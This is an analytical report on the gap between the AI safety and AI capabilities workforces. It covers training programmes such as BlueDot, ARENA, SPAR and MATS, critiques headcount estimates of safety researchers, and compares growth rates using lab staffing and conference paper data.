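# The talent gap between AI safety and AI capabilities research, and how to train junior safety researchers fast enough

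## How people enter AI safety and AI capabilities research

AI safety research aims mainly to prevent serious harm from AI systems, while AI capabilities research aims mainly to make those systems able to do more. The two fields require much the same skills, and the frontier labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models) hire for both. Most capabilities researchers come from universities and technology companies. Technical safety research recruits there too, but it also has its own training system, in which nonprofits run a sequence of free courses, bootcamps and fellowships, mostly with philanthropic money.

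Many people in AI safety think this system is too small and too slow. Judging whether they are right requires knowing who counts as a safety researcher, and the definitions are less conclusive than they seem.

### Where safety research and capabilities research overlap

A capabilities researcher might devise a training method that lets a model solve harder programming problems. A safety researcher in the branch called interpretability might trace which parts of a neural network produce a false answer, hoping to build a detector for dishonest models. Both are technical researchers because they study the systems themselves. Governance researchers study rules and institutions, such as how a regulator could check a company's safety tests.

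Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is part of both safety and capabilities research. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that would rate highly. BlueDot Impact's introductory course, *Technical AI Safety*, covers RLHF among the key safety techniques because it is a way to get a model to behave as people want. RLHF also helped greatly in turning raw text predictors into assistants that follow instructions, so an engineer who improves it could reasonably claim to work in either field.

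Safety and capabilities work are also hard to separate inside the frontier labs. MATS, a nonprofit that runs the largest safety research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and they described two kinds of safety job at these companies. Researchers explore new ideas, and production engineers build those ideas into the models that customers use. The engineers have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, factual accuracy or following instructions, so much of their day may go into protecting capabilities. Safety staff can reasonably be counted with or without these engineers, and including them gives a larger number.

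The definitions depend on a person's main aim. People counting researchers from outside can't observe that aim, so they rely on job titles, team names and what people write about themselves, which makes every headcount of either field somewhat ambiguous.

### The usual route into technical safety work

*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026) lays out the programmes in rough order of difficulty. With the jobs they lead to, the steps are these:

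1. An introductory course. BlueDot Impact began as reading groups in Cambridge in 2021 and now teaches online, in groups of about eight with a facilitator. Its technical course takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks, and costs the participant nothing. Philanthropy pays: Good Ventures, a foundation, lists a grant to BlueDot of about $25.6 million over three years, on the recommendation of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.
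2. A bootcamp. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, brings about 30 people to London for four or five weeks of programming exercises. They build and train a small language model, then learn interpretability, reinforcement learning and model testing. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and food. Its backers include Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of about £246,000, as Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records.
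3. A part-time project. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches newcomers with mentors for three months of remote work, typically at 5 to 20 hours a week. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. The field-building organisation Kairos runs SPAR and can fund computing costs, but participants work unpaid, often beside a job or a degree.
4. A full-time fellowship. MATS fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on a research project under a mentor. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, they receive $1,600 a week plus housing and travel, and strong projects can earn a funded extension of 6 or 12 months. Most of the money is philanthropic; Good Ventures' *MATS Research* (2024) records $3.4 million for two rounds of the programme.
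5. A junior post. The new researcher runs experiments or develops proofs on an agenda that somebody else has set, at a nonprofit, a frontier lab, a university or a government institute, and the employer pays. Some employers put a trial first. In its posting *Researcher (expression of interest)*, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offers visits of one to three months and expects to invite about half the visitors to stay.
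6. A senior post. A senior researcher chooses the questions, leads an agenda and supervises others. The employer pays here too. No course leads to this step, and it has no standard length; people get there by doing research for some years.

Few people go through every step. The roadmap advises machine learning researchers with several publications to apply only to the top fellowships or directly for jobs. People from physics, mathematics or software engineering need the earlier steps more. Physicists and mathematicians usually know how to do research but have written little code, and ARENA is the main way for them to close that gap. Software engineers can code but usually have little research experience, and a SPAR project may be their first research. The roadmap also warns that one part-time project will probably not be enough, because the aim at that stage is a publishable result and the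 first attempt often fails to produce one.

Selection gets much harsher along the way. Roughly 20 per cent of people who applied to between three and five SPAR projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with about 5 per cent of MATS applicants for summer 2026. The Anthropic Fellows Program took 32 people from more than 2,000 applications. According to the roadmap, which relies on anecdote here, the median person who gets a full-time place already has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference or something equivalent. MATS welcomes technical researchers without machine learning experience who can show research potential. These accounts may both be true, since being eligible to apply says little about the chance of getting in. But if the anecdotal account is even roughly right, full-time fellowships mostly redirect people who can already do research, and funders would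 be wrong to expect them to turn beginners into researchers.

An entrant who took the intensive course, the full bootcamp, one SPAR project and one MATS fellowship would spend about seven months in programmes, plus time waiting for them to start. ARENA's latest round started 12 weeks after applications closed, and the MATS round that begins in January 2027 closed to applicants 19 weeks earlier. Some waits overlap with other steps, but a rejection can delay an entrant by half a year, because MATS has run only two rounds a year. Given these dates, the roadmap's estimate that the median transition takes a year or more looks reasonable. Experience in other fields does not obviously make entry easier. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' work experience, who described entering the field as their most complicated career change, though the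 group is too small to show how common that is.

After the fellowship comes the narrowest point, because organisations cannot absorb all the capable juniors who now finish one.

Governance researchers follow a less structured path through policy fellowships, think tanks and government. The people MATS interviewed valued direct government experience more than policy projects done in isolation, though few of the 23 interviews concerned governance.

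### The route into capabilities research

In *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, a directory for outsiders, Larkin (2026) writes that most advice about frontier AI is aimed at "a PhD student, a lab intern, someone with a referral". This is a fair description of people on the conventional route. Students first take a three- or four-year degree in computer science, mathematics or a related subject. Many who want research posts then do a doctorate under a professor's supervision, commonly for four to six years. The university pays them a stipend, often from government or company grants. Summer internships at technology companies, which are well paid and usually last about three months, let students and employers assess each other. Those who then take a job learn from colleagues at the company's expense. Engineers often skip the doctorate and come from other software firms.

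Most people who enter a safety fellowship have already been to university, so it is misleading to say that the capabilities route takes far longer. Philanthropy pays for the year or so in which they move into safety, but not for their earlier education. Safety programmes therefore recruit from the pool of people with machine learning training, which universities and companies expand for their own reasons. People can also move from safety programmes into capabilities research. ARENA's participants learn to build a GPT-2 model and to apply standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and capabilities employers would value both skills.

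The main structural difference between the two fields is who pays for supervision and why. A university pays professors to supervise students as part of the job. A company trains its staff because it expects to sell what they make. Safety research outside the labs and a few government institutes often has no customers or tuition income, so each additional place in a programme needs a donor. There are few donors, and one of them, Coefficient Giving, has supported BlueDot, ARENA and MATS. It is also listed first among the principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), which announced a year's funding for a nonprofit that employs safety researchers. Kidd, of MATS, called the programme well funded by Coefficient Giving while appealing for more money to expand from 100 fellows a round to 120 and add an autumn round. A change in one grantmaker's strategy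 could therefore affect several steps of the pipeline at once, a risk with no close parallel in capabilities research.

The routes into safety and capabilities research overlap, because Anthropic runs its own safety fellowship and OpenAI announced one in April 2026. If the labs come to pay for a large share of safety training, the field will depend less on donors and more on the companies whose products its researchers examine.

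### Three claims about the gap

The case that safety is falling behind rests on three separate claims, and a person can accept one without the others.

One claim about the talent gap is that the workforce making AI more capable is growing faster than the workforce making it safe. BlueDot makes a similar claim, calling the gap between AI's advance and the growth of the safety and security workforce "the most dangerous mismatch of our time". But this compares the speed of a technology with the growth of a workforce. AI could advance quickly with a stable number of capabilities researchers if they had more computing power or better tools. The mismatch would then be real but the claim about talent would be false, so the two claims need separate evidence.

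The second claim is that senior safety researchers have too little time to train juniors or to write material from which juniors could learn alone. The main evidence about supervision comes from the MATS interviews. Interviewees said that a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality drops, even where there is money to hire more, and that organisations respond by hiring only people who need little guidance. However, some larger organisations had room for more people but could not hire them because of internal limits on headcount. MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and has an interest in the findings because it raises money to relieve this shortage. The interviews offer little evidence either way on training material. ARENA's curriculum is public, with online study groups for people who work through it alone, so people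 have found time to write at least one substantial course.

The claim that newcomers can become useful faster and more cheaply than they do now is hard to dispute for the first step, learning what the problems are. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, BlueDot had 400 participants in its first course in 2022 and had trained more than 10,000 people by 2026, with a staff of 20. Research training may not scale as well. The skill that MATS's interviewees found most elusive was research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and scope them without constant guidance, and several organisations thought a three-month fellowship was too short even to tell who has it. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. These requests would not conflict if separate programmes handled training and screening.

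### Why the balance might matter, and why it might not

All three claims reflect a worry that safety methods won't be ready before the systems that need them. The faster capabilities research moves, the less time there is to develop those methods. A safety field that doubled in size could still fall further behind if the systems it had to understand changed faster than it grew. The field is also small in absolute terms. In October 2026, BlueDot Impact published an interview with its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, that put the number of people working full time on making AI go well at two to three thousand.

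One objection to measuring the gap by headcount is that a few people produce most of the valuable research. MATS's own report gives this some support, suggesting that a person who can set a new agenda may be worth more to the field than several who carry out existing ones. On this view, funders should spend on finding and keeping exceptional researchers, because the hundredth competent junior adds little. The usual reply is that nobody can reliably identify exceptional researchers at the start, so the field needs a wide intake to find them. That reply is reasonable, but someone has to watch the juniors work for long enough to tell who is exceptional, and the senior researchers best able to judge have little time.

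Another objection is that the labs' decisions matter more than the number of safety researchers. Company leaders choose how much computing power safety teams get, whether to delay a release, and whether to accept a safeguard that makes a product slightly worse. A thousand more researchers outside the company would not directly change those choices, and a lab that ignores good safety work will ignore more of it too. However, a company or regulator that did want to be careful would need tested methods and people who understood them, and it could not train those people at short notice. The value of a larger workforce therefore depends partly on whether anyone with authority over the models uses its work, which training programmes do not control.

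## Counting the people who work on AI safety

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers. The most detailed recent count is by one person, Stephen McAleese, who posted it on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two sites where much of the field discusses its work. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical safety, which includes governance research, policy and advocacy. An FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount of work split among part-timers. McAleese's previous count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), was about 300 in technical safety and 100 in non-technical safety.

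By these figures, the technical field doubled in three years, but the total and the growth rate are both less certain than that suggests, for different reasons.

### How the 2025 count works

McAleese first made a list of organisations. He searched with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that browses the web and compiles reports, then visited the organisations' websites himself. His list had 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active, and 49 non-technical ones.

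He then estimated each organisation's FTEs from its team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its published research. He called each estimate "an intuitive guess". The largest technical entries are the UK government's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40) and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do (31). Many others are a single professor's group of three to ten people. The active technical organisations add up to 604 FTEs.

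The last step was to fit a curve to the years from 2010 to 2025. McAleese had no yearly counts to fit it to, so he built the earlier years out of the 2025 list:

N(t) = the sum of sᵢ over every organisation i that existed in year t

N(t) is the number of FTEs in year t, and sᵢ is the organisation's estimated size, which is held constant across years. An exponential curve fitted the technical series best, with annual growth of 21 per cent in FTEs and 24 per cent in organisations. At 21 per cent, a field doubles about every 3.6 years. For non-technical work, McAleese fitted a straight line and reported growth of about 30 per cent a year. Linear growth adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage rate keeps falling, and the 30 per cent must be some kind of average.

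### Why the growth rate is uncertain

The formula holds each organisation's size constant over time, as McAleese confirmed in the comments on LessWrong. Google DeepMind has 30 safety FTEs in the 2025 table, so the model also assigns it 30 in 2010, the year the company began. One commenter who had been around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worldwide then worked on the extreme risks of AI. McAleese agreed that the model's figure of about 50 for that year was too high.

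This assumption doesn't affect the 2025 total, but it overstates the field's size in earlier years and so lowers the estimated growth rate. For example, the model counts 40 safety FTEs at Anthropic in every year from 2021, but McAleese's own count in 2022 was 15. Kairos, which runs the SPAR programme, reported in its funding announcement, Kairos (2026), that it had grown from three staff in January 2026 to 12 later that year. A constant-size model would count 12 staff from its founding in 2024.

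The 2022 count used a different model, in which each organisation grew linearly from zero at its founding to its current size. That model gave growth of 28 per cent a year.

The published tables also give two other growth rates. The 2025 table's entries for organisations that existed in 2022 add up to 386 technical FTEs. Using that as the 2022 total, growth to 604 in 2025 is only about 16 per cent a year, but this method misses all growth inside organisations. The totals McAleese published, 277 in 2022 and 604 in 2025, give about 30 per cent a year, which counts any organisation McAleese failed to find the first time as new growth. The true rate could well lie between the two, but there is no particular reason to think it is 21 per cent.

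McAleese also finished the analysis in September, so it omits organisations founded later in 2025, which lowers both the total and the growth rate. The partial year probably explains only a little of the curves' apparent levelling off, although McAleese gave it as the reason when a commenter pointed out the trend. According to the table, new technical organisations added 136 FTEs in 2023, 83 in 2024 and 24 in the first nine months of 2025, which is equivalent to only 32 over a full year. A likelier explanation is that outsiders take a year or two to notice small new groups, while the model can't capture growth at older ones.

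### Who is missing, and who is counted by mistake

The most serious objection came from a commenter at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. He argued that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out the many academics who do safety research full time without using that label. McAleese agreed that he was using this count as a proxy for the number of people who work on AI safety. As an example, he said it would entirely miss a researcher who splits their time between new alignment methods and ordinary model testing.

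This omission makes the total too low, and the undercount may be growing. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that safety papers at major AI conferences rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and their authors probably don't all come from 70 organisations. If academic safety research is growing faster than the dedicated organisations, the estimated growth rate is too low as well.

The CHAI commenter also estimated that his own group had 18 FTEs, not the 10 listed in the table. An error of this size at one organisation hardly matters, but it casts doubt on the other entries, because CHAI should be easy to count from the public list of people on its website. It is also unclear whether such errors cancel out. McAleese's 2022 count gave CHAI 25, so his figures show the group shrinking by more than half when it may have shrunk by about a quarter.

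As the same commenter pointed out, most Chinese groups are missing, including some that do use the safety label. The technical table has only one clearly Chinese entry, a group of 10 at Peking University, while the non-technical table has several. These omissions lower the total by an unknown amount.

Safety researchers at the frontier labs are harder to count, because the labs' staff pages don't show who works on what. McAleese looked at the labs' published safety research and guessed how many people it would take to produce it, counting only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. His estimates were 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. Commenters thought these numbers were too low, and one put the DeepMind team at more than 40. McAleese accepted that he could be underestimating teams that had grown quickly.

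In a later Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that four labs had about 373 full-time safety staff, including some 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. OpenAI can't plausibly have gone from 15 safety researchers to 200 in six months. Most of the difference must come from how safety staff are defined, particularly whether engineers who make products safer are included. Replacing McAleese's entries for the labs with Olson's figure would raise the technical total from about 600 to about 900.

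Other errors inflate the count. The original technical table listed Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research sprints, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese removed the duplicate after a reader spotted it, and the total for active organisations fell from 620 to 604. The technical list also includes organisations that mainly train or host researchers, such as MATS (20 FTEs) and Constellation (18). Their staff work on AI safety, but a funder who wants to know how many people do research should leave most of them out.

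Overcounting is probably worse on the non-technical side. The table lists 25 FTEs at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A researcher there commented that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very advanced AI, and that broad groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute were probably overcounted too. McAleese replied that he had guessed a fraction for each organisation and might have set some too high. The largest non-technical entry is the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs, so a stricter rule for counting regulators' staff could cut the total by a tenth.

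The two counts also cover different people. The 2022 total of 277 included 80 people under "Other", mostly independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes. McAleese found them by going through the authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research. The 2025 table has no such row. Some of the 80 will have joined organisations on the new list, but leaving out the rest makes both the 2025 total and the growth since 2022 look smaller.

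McAleese's figures for past years rose sharply between his 2022 and 2025 analyses, but almost entirely because he changed his model, so the rise does not show that his current total is a large undercount. The 2022 analysis showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and the 2025 analysis showed more than 100. A LessWrong commenter reasoned that if McAleese tends to discover people years after they start, the current total could be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and also changed the model. The tables imply 108 FTEs for 2016, and 104 of those belong to organisations that were already in the 2022 count.

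### How other estimates compare

*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimates that there were about 400 such people, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 200 to 1,000, and that about three quarters of them did technical work. The estimate excludes people who were still training and those whose work might reduce the risk only indirectly.

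Hilton combined three estimates of the number of technical FTEs. A database of people and organisations gave a mean of 196, an adaptation of an earlier estimate that included academics gave 580, and McAleese's 2022 figures, slightly recategorised, gave 267. Their geometric mean is about 312. The same calculation for governance gives about 107. Because Hilton's estimate uses McAleese's figures, the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. The spread among the three estimates is more informative. The one that included academics was more than twice McAleese's, and applying that ratio to the 604 FTEs of 2025 would give about 1,300.

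Counting authors avoids the problem of labels but includes people who do little safety work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them with keywords and a language model. They found 9,634 authors whose papers matched safety keywords and no AI ethics keywords. Only 1,233 of these had written two or more of the papers in the collection. Most people who appear on a safety paper evidently work on safety only briefly or are helping with a colleague's project. Even 1,233 isn't a count of FTEs, because someone could write two safety papers in six years and spend most of their time on other things. The collection also leaves out preprints and forum posts, so it misses people who publish only there.

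No full count for 2026 seems to exist. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of published material on hiring in the field, looked for one in April 2026, named a count from 2023 as the latest good one, and ended by calling for a reliable estimate. It credits the 2023 count to Benjamin Todd but links to a post by Hilton.

The available figures for 2026 are round numbers. In April, Kairos and Constellation contrasted a few hundred people in non-research roles with "a few thousand researchers", without explaining how they had counted. Their figures may include some of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to complete fellowships that year. In October, BlueDot's chief executive mentioned two to three thousand full-time workers, a figure that is no better documented. Growth alone can't explain the gap between these figures and McAleese's estimate of 1,100 FTEs in September 2025. At his growth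 rates, that number would have reached just under 1,400 a year later. Either the larger figures are based on a wider definition or McAleese missed many people, and probably both are true.

The figure of 600 technical AI safety researchers in late 2025 is best treated as a low estimate that mostly covers dedicated organisations. A figure of about 1,000 is at least as plausible once lab staff and academics are included. A funder can safely conclude from these estimates that the field is small, but they are too rough to support a decision that depends on whether it grew by 20 or 30 per cent in a given year.

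### How to make a better count

Hilton spent about two days on his count. A better one would mainly take more care and a few weeks of work, rather than new methods.

1. Write the inclusion rule before making the list. It should settle the cases that move the total most: engineers who make lab products safer, academics who don't use the safety label, regulators' staff, people who run training programmes, and fellows. Putting each of these groups in its own column lets readers add up a narrow or a broad total for themselves.
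2. Collect names from at least two separate sources, such as team pages and conference papers, and remove duplicates. The overlap helps to show how many people both sources missed. Suppose one list has 600 names, another has 400, and 200 people are on both. The first list then contains half of the second, so it may contain about half of the field, which would make the field about 1,200 people. Well-connected researchers tend to be on both lists, so this method usually gives too low an answer. AI agents can do much of the searching; Kairos used one to find out where its former participants worked, then had people check each result.
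3. Give part-time workers a weight, and ask the organisation what it should be. If a quarter of the work at a 25-person centre is relevant, the centre counts as about 6 FTEs.
4. Repeat the count on the same date every year and keep the old lists. When an organisation turns up late, add it to the earlier years too, at the size it had then. Archived team pages can often supply that size. Growth then comes from comparing real counts, with no need to assume how each organisation developed.
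5. Publish a range. McAleese did this in 2022, giving 99 to 558 technical researchers, but he got there by adding up the lowest figure for every organisation and then the highest. That is right only if all the guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, many would cancel, and the range would shrink to roughly 200 to 375. Some errors really are shared, because a narrow definition lowers every entry at once. The counter should therefore work out one range for each definition and show them side by side.

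## Checking whether capabilities research is growing faster

Technical AI safety has probably grown by between 16 and 30 per cent a year since 2022. Nobody seems to have made a similar count of capabilities researchers, so the claim that their field is growing faster rests on indirect measures, mainly staff numbers at the frontier labs, papers at the leading machine learning conferences, and the labs' own publications. These measures conflict, because lab staff numbers are rising much faster than those at safety organisations, but safety makes up a fast-growing share of conference papers.

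### How fast the labs are growing

Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, estimated that the number of employees was growing by a factor of 2 per year at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at Google DeepMind. Most of the figures came from market research firms, which don't always publish their methods. Some were dated only by month or year, and Heninger found that assigning them different dates could change the yearly growth factor by as much as 0.4.

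Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database on AI companies, uses company statements and press reports instead. From Epoch's data, Heninger calculated yearly growth of 1.7-fold at OpenAI and 3-fold at Anthropic. The two kinds of source disagree most about OpenAI. Since the end of 2023, press reports have put its staff at about half the market researchers' estimates. Todd (2025), in *The case for AGI by 2030*, put OpenAI's staff at about 300 in 2021 and about 3,000 in early 2025. That is roughly 1.8-fold growth a year, which fits Epoch's data better.

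Better numbers for Anthropic appeared in 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. It had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its headcount therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year, which is between the two earlier estimates. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people during 2023, so annual growth has gradually slowed, from 3.5-fold in 2023 to about 3.1-fold in 2024 and 2.7-fold since.

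Press figures for headcount can lag badly when a company is growing this fast. In May 2026, a company profile by Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, still put Anthropic at around 3,000 employees. If that were right, Anthropic would have grown by more than three-quarters in under five months. The same lag could affect press figures for OpenAI and make its growth look slower than it is.

Epoch's figures for DeepMind count only the staff of Google's main AI division, while its figures for OpenAI cover the whole company, including support staff whose counterparts at Google work outside that division. DeepMind's growth of 40 per cent a year may therefore reflect the growth of research staff more closely than the other two labs' figures do. But Google also merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups, which added existing researchers to the count without adding anyone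 to the field.

### How many of the new employees do research

A lab can double its staff without doubling its research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the jobs that the labs were advertising in early March 2026 in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* Sales and related work made up 31 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and 28 per cent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 per cent a year earlier. Research made up only 12 per cent at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Much of the growth in sales hiring was in technical jobs helping customers use AI, so even a job title containing "engineer" is weak evidence that the person works on models.

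Postings are a weak guide to hiring, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. They also show whom a company wants to add, and say nothing about the staff it already has. Still, they allow a rough calculation. Anthropic added about 4,360 people between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If 12 per cent of them were researchers, it gained about 520. The growth rate then depends on how many researchers it had at the start, which is not public:

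- If half of the original 940 employees were researchers, research staff grew by about 53 per cent a year.
- If 35 per cent were, research staff grew by about 72 per cent a year.
- If 20 per cent were, research staff grew by about 114 per cent a year.

All three rates are far below the growth of Anthropic's total staff, about 170 per cent a year, and far above any estimate for safety organisations. The 12 per cent is probably too low for the whole period, since sales took up a smaller share of postings in 2025. It may also leave out engineers whose work makes models more capable, such as those Anthropic was hiring to build the simulated tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning. Whether they count as researchers depends on the definition. On the other hand, the 12 per cent includes safety researchers, so hiring someone to study deceptive models at Anthropic counts as growth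 in capabilities research.

A bigger problem is that labs recruit many of their researchers from universities, other technology companies and each other. A professor who leaves a university for OpenAI adds to OpenAI's headcount without adding to the number of people in the field. Research staff at the labs could therefore grow by 70 per cent a year while the total number of capabilities researchers grew much more slowly. The move may still matter, because a researcher at a frontier lab has far more computing power and works directly on the strongest models. But this kind of hiring isn't evidence that people are entering capabilities research faster than safety research.

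### Where the 30 to 40 per cent figure comes from

People who write about the talent gap often repeat that capabilities research grows by 30 to 40 per cent a year. The figure appears, for example, in an LLM-written summary attached to Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page updated in January 2026. It seems to have no primary source. It traces back to a reader's comment on LessWrong under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese's count of the safety field. The commenter compared McAleese's 21 per cent growth rate for safety with a passage from Todd's article and concluded that capabilities research was growing "more like 30-40% per year".

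Todd gives no such figure, but says that OpenAI grew from 300 to 3,000 employees, that Anthropic and DeepMind had grown more than threefold since 2021, and that the number of machine learning papers roughly doubles every two years. Todd also warns that it is hard to define who is advancing capabilities, as opposed to selling products or doing other machine learning research.

The commenter did not show a calculation for the 30 to 40 per cent estimate, but two of these numbers give roughly that range. Papers that double every two years grow by 41 per cent a year, and a company that triples in four years grows by 32 per cent a year. OpenAI's tenfold growth would give nearly 80 per cent. The estimate is one reader's informal judgement about a mixture of papers and company headcounts. It may be a sensible guess for the whole field, which should be growing more slowly than the leading labs, but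 it is too informal to cite as a measurement.

The wiki's summary is also inconsistent. It gives safety growth of 21 to 24 per cent a year, but puts the field at about 400 FTEs in 2022 and about 1,100 three years later. That is growth of 40 per cent a year, as fast as the highest rate claimed for capabilities. The 40 per cent is not reliable either, because McAleese's two counts differ in what they cover. But anyone who takes both totals at face value has no grounds for saying that safety is falling behind.

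### What the growth rates do to the ratio

The usual worry concerns the ratio R, the number of capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. If capabilities research grows at a yearly rate c and safety research at a yearly rate s, the ratio after t years is:

R(t) = R(0) × ((1 + c) / (1 + s))ᵗ

Suppose capabilities research grows by 35 per cent a year, the middle of the commenter's range, and safety by McAleese's 21 per cent. Then 1.35 / 1.21 is about 1.12, so the ratio rises by about 12 per cent a year and doubles in a little over six years. A field with 20 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher would have 40 by then. Other plausible inputs give very different answers:

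| Safety growth per year | Capabilities growth per year | Yearly change in the ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 35% | +12% | doubles in 6.3 years |
| 30% | 35% | +4% | doubles in 18 years |
| 16% | 40% | +21% | doubles in 3.7 years |
| 21% | 70% | +40% | doubles in 2 years |
| 40% | 35% | −4% | halves in 19 years |

The second and third rows use the ends of the range for technical safety. The fourth uses a growth rate like the one calculated above for Anthropic's researchers, and the last uses the 40 per cent implied by McAleese's published totals. The estimates on balance suggest that the ratio is widening, but they are too rough to show how fast. A funder who plans around a doubling in exactly six years is relying on two weak estimates.

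None of these rates can continue for long. Heninger extended the growth in staff numbers to 2047 and got 32 billion employees at OpenAI, several times the world's current population. The calculation is useful for the next few years at most.

### Safety's share of conference papers

Papers are easier to count than people, and their trend is the opposite. In 2026, researchers classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, a compound growth rate of about 60 per cent a year. The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS takes place at the end of the year. This probably makes little difference to the percentage, since the three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers, but it makes the number of papers in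 2026 too low.

The classifier was a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which read each paper's title and abstract and placed it in one of four classes:

1. AI safety, meaning the safety of frontier systems and the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend.
2. Truthfulness, reliability and explainability.
3. Ethics and fairness.
4. General capabilities.

The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper. The largest topics were interpretability, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, and alignment training, with 457. Adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail, came next with 298.

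The researchers acknowledge that the boundaries between the classes are fuzzy. Interpretability papers can fall under safety or explainability, depending on their stated purpose. Alignment training is harder to classify because it includes methods like RLHF, which belong to both safety and capabilities research. A strict reader might count many of those papers as capabilities research.

Allowing for that objection makes the trend smaller but does not remove it. Even if all 457 alignment training papers had appeared in 2026 and none counted as safety, the 2026 share would still be about 4.5 per cent, 15 times the 2019 share. The researchers also did not try to judge how much each paper reduces the risk of a catastrophe, because they had found that language models did this poorly. A narrow paper on a new way to trick a chatbot therefore counts as much as one that changes how labs test for deception.

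Changing the definition of safety research can make its measured share several times larger or smaller. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2 per cent of AI research published from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, well above the conference figure for 2019. The gap probably comes from a wider definition and a different set of publications, and reading the two figures as a trend would be a mistake. The growth in the conference share is more credible than its level because the same model applied the same rules to every year.

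### The labs' own publications

Conference papers reveal little about priorities inside the labs, so *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looked at what the labs publish themselves. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which starts only in 2023. A Google language model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study then rounded each safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company.

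Safety's share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. The fall at Anthropic surprised the author, since the company has the strongest reputation for safety. It may have happened because Anthropic's product teams began to publish more while its safety research held steady. The rise at OpenAI is based on 59 posts over ten years, about six a year, so a few extra announcements could account for much of it.

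The method also counts a short blog post the same as a year-long research project. DeepMind's index lists ordinary research papers, while the other two companies put selected work on their front pages, and the author thought DeepMind's share was the closest to how its researchers spend their time. Commercial secrecy probably also makes safety look like a larger part of a lab's work than it is, because a lab can publish a safety method without losing much but has reason to keep a better training method from competitors. If that secrecy has increased as the labs compete harder, safety's share of publications would rise even with no change in the work. These data don't show whether the labs are shifting towards safety or away from it, but they make it harder to claim that all of them are neglecting it more each year.

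### How staff counts and paper counts can both be right

The two measures disagree mainly because they cover different people. McAleese counted people at organisations devoted to safety. The researchers who classified the conference papers also searched them for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text was available. Most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety field, mainly the kind of academic missing from McAleese's count. The search misses perhaps a tenth of affiliations, which is far too few to change this conclusion.

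The researchers concluded that funders should put more effort into improving the quality and relevance of work by people already interested in safety, and less into raising the number of papers and researchers. If hundreds of academics now write safety papers without having gone through a fellowship, helping some of them choose better problems could be cheaper than training newcomers. The range of topics supports this, since only nine papers in the collection were about AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Only five were about model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. But much safety research appears in preprints, reports and forum posts, so the conference figures probably overstate how neglected these topics are.

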